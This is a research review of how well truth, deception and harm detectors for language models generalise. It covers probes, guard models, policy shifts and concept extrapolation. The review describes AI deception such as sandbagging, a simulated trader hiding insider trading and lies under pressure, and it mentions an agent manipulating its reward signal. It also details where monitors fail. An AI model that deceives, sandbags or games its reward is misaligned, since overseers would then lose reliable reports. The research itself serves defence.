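Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven collections, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe for each collection. The probes transferred well among three collections of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the collections on biology or arithmetic.

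They also compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was below 0.5 for most pairs. When they forced each probe to use few of the model's internal numbers, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

Ying and colleagues object that such angles are misleading. In their own data, the model's 8,192 internal numbers vary along fewer than 100 directions to any real extent, so two probes can have very different weights and still give nearly the same answers. They propose a different cosine for two probes *w_A* and *w_B*:

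*w_A*ᵀ*Σw_B* / (√(*w_A*ᵀ*Σw_A*) · √(*w_B*ᵀ*Σw_B*))

where *Σ* records how the internal numbers vary together across the test texts. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. That is less surprising than it sounds. One of the two probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores agree with it must do well too. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because training the second probe requires them.

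The objection also doesn't cast doubt on the failures, because Azizian and colleagues measured them by AUC. In another test, they trained on six collections and tried to ensure that no more than 30% of the wrong answers in the seventh would pass as correct.

| Method for setting the threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
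|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Calibration on the six collections | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| More cautious calibration for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The default threshold missed the target only slightly on average, but in a fifth of cases it accepted about 69% or more of the wrong answers. The cautious method accepted less than 30% of the wrong answers in at least 80% of cases, but it also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

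### New wording

Much smaller changes to statements can also make truth probes less accurate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the words badly. On simple statements, the probes' AUCs started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in four model families and four collections of questions.

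These probes were both trained and tested on the altered text, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. It shows that true and false statements become harder to separate inside the model, even with labelled examples in the new form. Some of that may be because the altered text is harder to read, since a typo in a city's name can hide which city the statement is about. This is less likely to explain the result for translation, which lowered AUC considerably without raising perplexity.

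Haller and colleagues trained non-linear probes on negated statements and found that negation did not hurt these probes' performance. They conclude that earlier probes failed to generalize to negation because of flaws in the probes themselves. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weak models instead. Model size doesn't resolve the disagreement, since Haller and colleagues' largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the steepest decline in one of their comparisons.

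### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in how far the new domain is from the training domain. Moving between lists of plain facts, or between trivia collections, is a short step, and everyone who tried it found reasonable transfer. Moving from trivia to arithmetic is a longer step. Moving from definitions to fiction also looks like a long step, yet the probes of Ying and colleagues transferred.

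A second difference, probably as important, is the source of the false statements. Ying and colleagues mostly gave the model ready-made statements about well-known facts, so a false statement contradicted something the model had learned. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. A model that answers wrongly may not have learned the right answer, in which case its internal numbers could be like those for a true statement. A probe would then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which may well differ between recalling a name and adding up a bill. The trivia filter of Bao and colleagues fits this explanation, because it was also applied to a model's own answers and let most of the wrong ones through.

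This doesn't explain why Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts beat probes trained on MMLU, while Azizian and colleagues found that training on the target task worked best. The reason may be that MMLU mixes many subjects, with only about 70 training examples for each.

The evidence for a general truth direction is good for simple statements of facts the model has learned, weak for detecting a model's mistakes on a new type of task, and weaker still for detecting lies told under social pressure.

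### One deception detector or several

A deceptive text needn't contain a false statement, so some researchers train probes on the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used pairs of examples in which the model gives the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They left out the last five words or word parts of the statement so that the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

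The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The researchers therefore wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, as well as general pairs. They tested the probes on ten collections of the model's own honest and deceptive replies.

The standard instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on samples from three of the ten collections, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe separately for each collection gave 0.797.

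That larger gain comes from choosing the best probe for each collection after seeing the results, so some of it must be luck. To check how much, Natarajan and colleagues split each collection in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so most of the gain probably isn't luck. They also generated new test sets for each of the 16 types. The probe written for a type ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12.

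Even the matched probes scored well below probes trained on labelled examples from the test collection itself, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the best matched one 0.697. In one of these cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company. It answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

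Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which types of deception worry them and to use matching probes. This is sensible for known dangers, but an organisation can't choose a matching probe for a type of deception that nobody has thought of.

### Role-play and following instructions

The Boeing case suggests that some probes detect departures from instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 replies from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the characters. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally says, even if the character would believe it.

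In the first test, each reply kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, true and false replies both followed the character's prompt. The third test separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3.

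| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New mixture by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

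All four earlier probes look usable if judged by the first column alone. In the second column, where the prompt no longer revealed the answer, two of them ranked the replies backwards. On the test of obedience, every earlier probe scored far below 0.5 except one that isn't in the table, and that one ranked truth backwards on two of the other tests. The probe with the largest training set had the worst score in the last column, so more training examples don't fix the problem.

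### Training on many domains

The new mixture in the table contains true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. For those questions, only a false answer follows the instruction, so truth and obedience don't go together as they usually do.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that in ordinary chats, true replies score 1 point higher than false ones on a general sign of truth and 2 points higher on a sign of obedience. A simple probe uses these differences as its weights, so it scores true replies 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points higher. If the prompt calls for a falsehood, the difference in obedience becomes −2 and the total becomes 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the probe ranks false replies above true ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both kinds of chat, the difference in obedience averages 0. The probe then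 ignores obedience and scores true replies 1 point higher in both settings.

The test with a shared prompt resembles those added examples because the prompt calls for a falsehood in both, so the 0.976 doesn't come from an entirely new kind of problem. Von Klinski and colleagues also found that passing the known checks doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on other tests. On the newer model Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the test of obedience and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

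Ying and colleagues tried the remedy on a larger scale by training one probe on all their domains together, including sycophantic lies and the set with inverted labels. It did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. This shows that a single direction can work in all of these domains, even though training on one domain usually doesn't produce it. They left no domain out of training, so the result doesn't show that the direction would work in an unseen one.

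Azizian and colleagues trained on six question collections and tested on a seventh, but this didn't close the gap on the seventh. Combining the six separate probes didn't close it either, even when they used labels from the seventh collection to weight them. A more flexible detector built from 16 small neural networks did no better.

Six datasets may be too few, but variety matters more than number. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Liu, Chen, Cheng and He in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks. Another forty trivia datasets would contain no case where answering truthfully means disobeying the prompt, so the probe could still be detecting obedience instead of truth. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

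### Restricting what a probe can use

Developers who lack examples from enough domains can instead limit the directions a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception, then tested them on a simulated trader concealing insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They found the 100 directions along which the model's internal numbers varied most in the training texts, then looked for a small subset that would transfer.

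| Directions available to the probe | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All internal numbers | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that role-play data alone can train a good detector, provided someone picks the right directions. The language model in the middle row picked directions without any data from the new domains. It described the contrast between the training texts at each end of a direction and rated how likely that contrast was to carry over. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The directions with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set, so a developer can't use weight size to find the good ones.

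In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then reduced every text to three numbers, its positions along the three main directions in which the characters differed, and trained the probe on those numbers. They did the same for sycophancy, using flatterers and critics.

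Across five collections of deceptive texts and five of sycophantic ones, this improved transfer for most pairs of collections. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly, but some scores fell when the training and test texts came from the same collection. The sycophancy collections formed two groups, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them, so even "sycophantic" may be too broad a category for one detector. The test sets were small. In the smallest, which had 22 texts, moving one text from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 0.09.

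The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, so none of them shows how probes behave on the strongest current systems.

### Statements about things that don't exist

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) came closest to testing a probe on material new to both the probe and the language model. They invented places, medicines and words, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether this is true, so the correct label is "neither". Their other statements were about real cities, medicines and words.

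Probes with only two answers, true and false, often confidently labeled these statements, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a statistical method that let the probes decline to answer. The equivalent in the mushroom app would be a confident "edible" for a species that neither the detector nor the encoder had ever seen.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's detector combines three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and uses every word of the statement. Across 16 models it did better than the two-answer probes, both on the type of statement it was trained on and when transferred between cities, medicines and words. But its training data included labelled examples of invented names, so it may partly have learned to recognise names that look made up. A better test would use a medicine approved after the model's training ended, which has an ordinary name and a true answer that the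 model can't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after the training period in future work.

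## Testing detectors of harm on new kinds of harm

Many companies run a guard model alongside a language model to check users' requests and block the harmful ones. People keep finding new ways to misuse language models, so a guard model will eventually receive requests involving a kind of harm that its training data didn't include. Researchers can test how well it detects new kinds of harm as they do for truth and deception, by leaving some kinds out of training and scoring the detector on them. An added difficulty is that what a service counts as harmful, unlike whether Paris is the capital of France, is partly the company's decision and can change while the requests stay the same.

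### Guard models with topics left out

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built LEG, a small guard model that labels a request safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe. One of their training sets, WildGuardMix, sorts unsafe requests by topic. They picked four topics at random, removed every training request on those topics and retrained LEG. LEG only had to recognise that a test request was unsafe, not name its topic. The table gives F1 on a 100-point scale.

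| Topic | Verdict, full training | Verdict, topic left out | Marked words, full training | Marked words, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

On three of the four topics, LEG's verdicts were about as good when it had no training examples from that topic. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that it learned general signs of unsafe requests instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. They consider its F1 of 62.2 on copyright, the fourth topic, reasonable for a topic it had never seen, which seems generous. If every test request on a topic is unsafe, as their description of the dataset suggests, there can be no false alarms, and F1 equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the share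 of requests caught. LEG would then have caught only about 45% of copyright requests with the topic left out, compared with about 77% after full training.

The random choice of topics also partly explains the three successes. When disinformation was left out, the training set still had separate topics for misinformation that causes material harm and for defamation. Leaving out all the topics about false information would be a harder test, like holding out a whole genus of mushrooms.

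No other topic in the dataset closely resembles copyright. A request for the full text of a novel may contain no alarming words, because the harm depends on who owns the text. Even after full training, LEG marked the unsafe words less accurately for copyright than for any other topic.

LEG depends heavily on a few words. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words it had marked most confidently in each request, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix. A version trained and tested on another dataset, AEGIS2.0, fell from 86.5 to 40.4. This doesn't prove that LEG takes a shortcut, since a request with its harmful words hidden may be harmless. But a guard model that depends this heavily on a few words is likely to miss new harms that people can request in ordinary language.

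Language models' own refusals show a similar weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, after a standard form of safety training, models answered harmfully 29.7% of the time for kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and 16.5% of the time for more common kinds. A better training method lowered these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the rate for rare kinds was still 1.7 times the rate for common ones. Rarity may not be the only cause, because some rare kinds of harm may also be harder to recognise.

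A guard model can also block a new kind of harm without alerting its developers that the harm is new. *ProGuard* (2025) tested for this by removing half the categories from guard models' written lists of harms. The models then had to classify each unsafe item as inside or outside the shortened list. Most did poorly, although the paper's own model did better.

### New categories of image

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested guard models, which detect harmful images, on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. They had trained their own guard model, SafeVision, on more than 500,000 images in ten other categories, one of them "safe". On the new categories, SafeVision did about as well as two general models that accept images, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. Two other guard models, LLaVAGuard and LlamaGuard3, did much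 worse.

In this test, each model received a written policy that defined the new category, along with four examples described in words. As in zero-shot learning, someone had to know about the new harm and describe it first. The result shows how well the models apply a new definition, which is useful to a company that has just discovered a new kind of misuse, but not whether the models would have noticed the misuse on their own.

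Most of the categories weren't very new to SafeVision either. The definitions it trained with mention alcohol, illegal drugs, guns, fires and bullying, and its training set had about 28,000 images of weapons and substance abuse. Only gambling and cults have no obvious counterpart there.

The specialised models' poor results should also be interpreted cautiously. LlamaGuard3 can't process written examples, so it had less help than the others. Xu and colleagues say that LLaVAGuard fails on unseen categories, citing two other collections, of weapons and of people hanging themselves, where it got every image wrong. But they also list weapons and self-harm among the categories in LLaVAGuard's own dataset. LLaVAGuard was right 91.1% of the time on cigarettes, which they place in the same category as weapons.

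Specialised training may instead have damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. In an example from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the guard model QwenGuard answered a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching in a picture with a safety report on the street. A model like that may also ignore the definition of a new category. The smaller version of SafeVision, for example, tended to keep to its old categories even when the policy defined new ones.

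### Probes for harmful requests

Detecting harmful requests with a linear probe on the language model's internal activations takes less compute, but the results on new data vary widely. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same sources as their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and simple classifiers that counted words did equally well.

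*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found fairly good transfer from WildGuardMix to other datasets, but precision was low. It attributes this mainly to the datasets defining "harmful" differently. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each subtype of harm and combined them by taking the highest score. The combination worked well on new data in the middle layers of a Llama model, but in a Qwen model it labelled too many harmful requests safe. The safe requests in that test were school maths problems, which are easy to recognise as safe.

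*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a harder test. The training data came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The requests are grouped into eight types, and each probe was trained on seven types and tested on the eighth. Across four language models, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.728, so the probes were using more than alarming words.

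Tsatsos also tested whether probes still work after a company updates its model, by applying each probe unchanged to two successors of the original model: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. In the successors, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, so the angle between directions was a poor guide to transfer, as it was for truth probes. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own weights, so rotation in other directions needn't affect it.

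Changing the dataset hurt performance more. OR-Bench has 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The original models' probes had AUCs between 0.669 and 0.840 on this dataset, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign requests. Their AUCs on OR-Bench had changed by less than 0.05, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have seen almost no sign of the extra false alarms.

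A threshold chosen on XSTest failed in the opposite direction. It caught 90% of the unsafe requests there but only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. The default threshold caught far more of the same toxic requests. The XSTest threshold probably did worse because it was set on requests the probes had trained on. Training pushes the scores of those requests far apart, so a high threshold still catches most of the unsafe ones, but it misses more new requests because their scores are less extreme. If so, setting the threshold on held-out requests would have avoided some of the failure.

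### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A worked example shows how far a threshold can drift while AUC stays the same. Suppose a probe's scores for safe requests and for harmful ones each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags every score above 0. Under these assumptions,

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the two averages and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Only the distance matters, so AUC doesn't change if all the scores move up or down together.

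| Dataset | Average, safe | Average, harmful | AUC | Harmful requests caught | Safe requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| New, lower scores | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 1% |
| New, higher scores | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 99% | 69% |

If 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the probe misses about 35 of them on the second dataset. On the third it misses almost none, but it blocks about 660 harmless requests.

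The makers could reset the threshold with safe requests alone, which are much easier to collect than examples of a new harm. On the second dataset, a threshold of −0.86 would flag 5% of safe requests and catch 64% of harmful ones. But the safe requests have to resemble the ones that the detector wrongly flags in use. The probes that Tsatsos tested hardly ever flagged ordinary instructions, so a developer who aimed to flag 5% of those would generally lower the threshold and block even more of the requests that only sound harmful.

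No threshold can make up for a poor ranking. If the scores on OR-Bench followed bell curves of equal width, the best of the four original probes would have to flag 45% of the benign requests to catch 90% of the toxic ones, and the worst would have to flag 75%.

### Poisonous mushrooms of new species

The same conflict between ranking and threshold appears in a real version of the mushroom app. Zhang, Zhao and Li (2022), in *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms*, collected photographs of 250 poisonous and 200 edible mushrooms found in China. No species appears twice, so all 90 mushrooms in the test set were of species absent from training. The task was to label each one poisonous or edible, without naming the species.

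The best of four networks, with an AUC of 0.809, missed about 12 of the 48 poisonous mushrooms and wrongly flagged about 10 of the 42 edible ones. The network with the lowest AUC, 0.735, missed only about 8 poisonous mushrooms because it flagged mushrooms more readily. Someone who relied on the best network would be told that a quarter of the poisonous mushrooms were edible, yet Zhang and colleagues consider their models usable in practice. The split was by species, so a new genus could be harder to classify.

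Larger mushroom collections exist, but their usual scores don't answer this question. *FungiTastic* (2024) uses records from Denmark in which many test species are missing from the training data. One of its scores penalises systems for confusing poisonous and edible species. According to the 2025 conference version of *FungiTastic* (2025), the rule comes from the annual FungiCLEF contest and has three cases:

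- no penalty if the named species and the true one are both poisonous or both edible
- a penalty *c_p* if the true species is poisonous and the named one is edible
- a penalty *c_e* in the opposite case

Calling a webcap a death cap would therefore carry no penalty, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to eat it. A separate scenario penalises failing to recognise that a species is new. A system could do well on the first score by handling familiar species correctly, and on the second by flagging new species without judging whether they are poisonous. Neither score shows how often a system calls a new poisonous species edible. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes how that year's contest moved to recognising rare species from a few examples each, so it doesn't measure this error either.

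### When the policy changes

In the tests so far, the items were new but the attribute was supposed to mean the same thing. Piao and colleagues' benchmark, SafeEditBench, keeps the images and changes the definition of "unsafe". It has about 60 pairs of images, each made up of an original and a copy in which an image editor has replaced only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies, L1 to L5. L1 allows everything, L2 allows sexually suggestive images, L3 and L4 are close to common standards, and L5 forbids even a kiss. They labelled no images unsafe under L1 and 59% unsafe under L5.

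Piao and colleagues trained a general model, Qwen2.5, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five, with the policy's text as part of the input. They used both supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
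| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model with supervised training on L1 failed completely on every other policy. The right answer under L1 is always "safe", so the model learned to give that answer under every policy. Supervised training on L5 did less damage. Compared with the untrained model, the losses were 6.8 points on L1 and 1.4 on L2, although Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe.

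The untrained model's scores are at least as worrying. It flagged more than half the images under a policy that allows everything, so its answers evidently depended more on a prior notion of harm than on the policy's text. It scored 70.3 on L5, below the 74.2 that flagging every image would score. Piao and colleagues' best remedy, reinforcement learning on edited pairs, raised the average over the five policies only from 48.7 to 49.4.

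Unlike a new kind of harm, a change of policy changes the correct labels for familiar items. A picture of a kiss is safe under L1 and unsafe under L5, but a detector that receives only the image must give it the same label under both. Since 59% of the images change label between these two policies, such a detector can label at most 41% of them correctly under both, and the rest under only one. Its average accuracy over the two policies therefore can't exceed 70.5%, however many images it trains on. To do better, it must receive the policy as a second input and use it.

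The mushroom app would have the same problem if its makers changed the meaning of "poisonous" from "harmful when cooked" to "harmful when raw". Morels would then be labelled poisonous instead of edible. A detector that had learned the first meaning perfectly would misclassify them, and photographs of new species wouldn't show why.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant passages from a written policy and uses them to judge a text. One language model writes an argument that the text breaks the rules, another writes a defence, and a third decides. When the safety policy was replaced with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system judged 90 of 100 edits correctly without further training, where guessing would give 50. This is encouraging, but language models have already learned a lot about vandalism in training. A policy that contradicts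 common sense, as L1 and L5 do, would better test whether the system follows the policy as written.

Differences in labeling policy may also explain part of the failures on new datasets. XSTest labels requests by what a well-behaved model should refuse, whereas OR-Bench relies on its own moderation process. A probe trained on one and tested on the other is therefore tested on both new requests and a somewhat different definition of "unsafe". To separate the two effects, people can relabel a sample of the new requests under the old policy. If the detector agrees with those labels but not with the new dataset's own labels, the attribute has transferred and the disagreement comes from the change in definition.

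## Deciding what the attribute means when the categories change

When a company changes its policy on harmful images, the correct labels change, but someone can still write the new ones down. A change in the categories themselves may leave nobody able to say what the correct label is. It depends on what happens to the class-attribute table:

- The table gains a row. The deadly webcap is a new category, but "gills", "ring" and "poisonous" mean what they meant before, so an expert can fill in its row.
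- Rows split or merge. Suppose a genetic study finds that the app's "field mushroom" is really two species, one of them poisonous. The old "edible" label is then right for some photographs and wrong for others, and an expert has to sort them again.
- A column loses its agreed use. If someone asks whether an AI system can be harmed, two people may agree on everything the system does and still disagree on whether "harmed" applies to it.

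Some changes fall in between. The common inky cap is safe for most people unless they also drink alcohol, so the makers can't properly label it poisonous or not poisonous until they decide whose risk the column describes. They know all the relevant facts, though, and can add a column for drinkers.

Zero-shot benchmarks test only the added row, a new category whose correct attributes are already known. In the animal data, the students' table already held an answer for each "unseen" animal. Even SafeEditBench, which changes the definition of "unsafe", has a label for every image under every policy. A benchmark needs such labels to produce a score, so it can't test cases where nobody knows how to apply the attribute correctly.

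### A goal written in terms that no longer exist

A system's ontology is the set of states or things by which it describes the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an artificial agent whose programmers wrote its goal in terms of its first ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, it may face an ontological crisis, in which the goal is undefined in the new ontology and the agent can't plan towards it until the goal has a meaning again.

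Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. The agent's formula for temperature then has nothing to apply to.

Defining the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. But the programmers care about the region's temperature, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. The paper therefore tries to translate the goal itself.

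The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Let *U* give the value of each state in the old model. The method looks for a map *φ* that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and a second map *φ*⁻¹ that goes the other way. It works as follows:

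1. Start from a state in the new model and use *φ* to translate it into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the prediction back with *φ*⁻¹ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, and also compare the sensor readings that each model predicts.
5. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
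6. Give each new state *s* the average value of the old states it maps to, *U*(*φ*(*s*)).

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, with rounded values.

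| New square | Old squares it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But that goal is easy to translate because the sensors identify the right end in both models. The last column applies the same map to standing in the left half of the corridor, a goal that the paper doesn't test. The middle square gets a value of 0.5 even if the agent knows exactly where it is, because "left half" was never defined for a middle square. If a translated "poisonous" score came out at 0.5, a user would need to know whether more evidence could settle it or whether the old concept doesn't apply.

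de Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and meant to start a discussion. It requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions, it doesn't cover continuous models, and it isn't practical for large ones. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, for example, each model would have about a million states and each map about a trillion entries. The search also got stuck at several different solutions, so separate runs could translate the same goal differently.

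### When a concept is sure to carry over

Some concepts translate between models more reliably than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a condition under which translation is guaranteed. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*, but use different hidden variables to explain them. In each model, the hidden variables account for everything that *X₁* and *X₂* have in common. A hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from those in any other such model if and only if it can be worked out from *X₁* alone and also from *X₂* alone.

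Whatever explains the connection between two parts of a system must contain the information found in both. In a gas at equilibrium, two separate portions have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. So a model that doesn't include atoms must still determine the temperature if it predicts and explains the two portions equally well. This partly solves the temperature example.

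It also suggests which parts of "poisonous" are robust. If a toxin is always in both the cap and the stem of a mushroom or in neither, examining either part shows whether the toxin is present. Any future chemistry that fully explains what caps and stems have in common must then also determine whether it is present. But examining caps and stems can't show whether the mushroom will make a particular person ill, because that also depends on the person.

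The theorem still works if its conditions hold only approximately. But people usually adopt a new model because it predicts something better, and the guarantee covers only observations on which the two models agree. The two corridor models, for instance, disagree about how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other.

### Several extensions of one concept

Even when translation is possible, more than one way of doing it may be reasonable. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the breakdown of old concepts "model splintering" and extending them "concept extrapolation". He places all such changes on a continuum, from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to adopting a new physics.

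Armstrong's examples show that a concept can have one successor, several, or none. Inertial mass has essentially one successor in relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. The four elements of ancient Greek physics have no real successor, although some predictions based on them are still correct, such as that a stone sinks in a pond.

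Training data can also leave open what an attribute means. In the mushroom app's original table, "poisonous" and "has a cup" fit the labels of all five species equally well. The earlier experiments on correlated attributes mostly dealt with milder cases, in which some training images showed one attribute without the other.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) states the difficulty mathematically. Two models that agree on every observed attribute value can still disagree on new ones unless further assumptions relate the new values to the observed ones.

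Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, therefore train several classifiers that must all fit the labelled examples. The method then selects the unlabelled items from the new setting on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those items. For the app, one classifier might learn to detect cups and another to detect some sign of the toxin.

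The unlabelled items matter because they show which features vary separately in practice. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes those two features the useful candidates.

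The makers also have to guess how often the candidate concepts disagree in the new setting. Daniels and colleagues tested two versions of ACE on six collections of images and texts. The version that assumed disagreement on at least half the items beat earlier methods when this was true but did poorly when the real share was lower, presumably because it forced the classifiers to disagree on items where the concepts agree. The researchers used test labels to match classifiers to concepts, so the results show whether the intended concept was among the candidates, but not whether the method could have picked it out without those labels.

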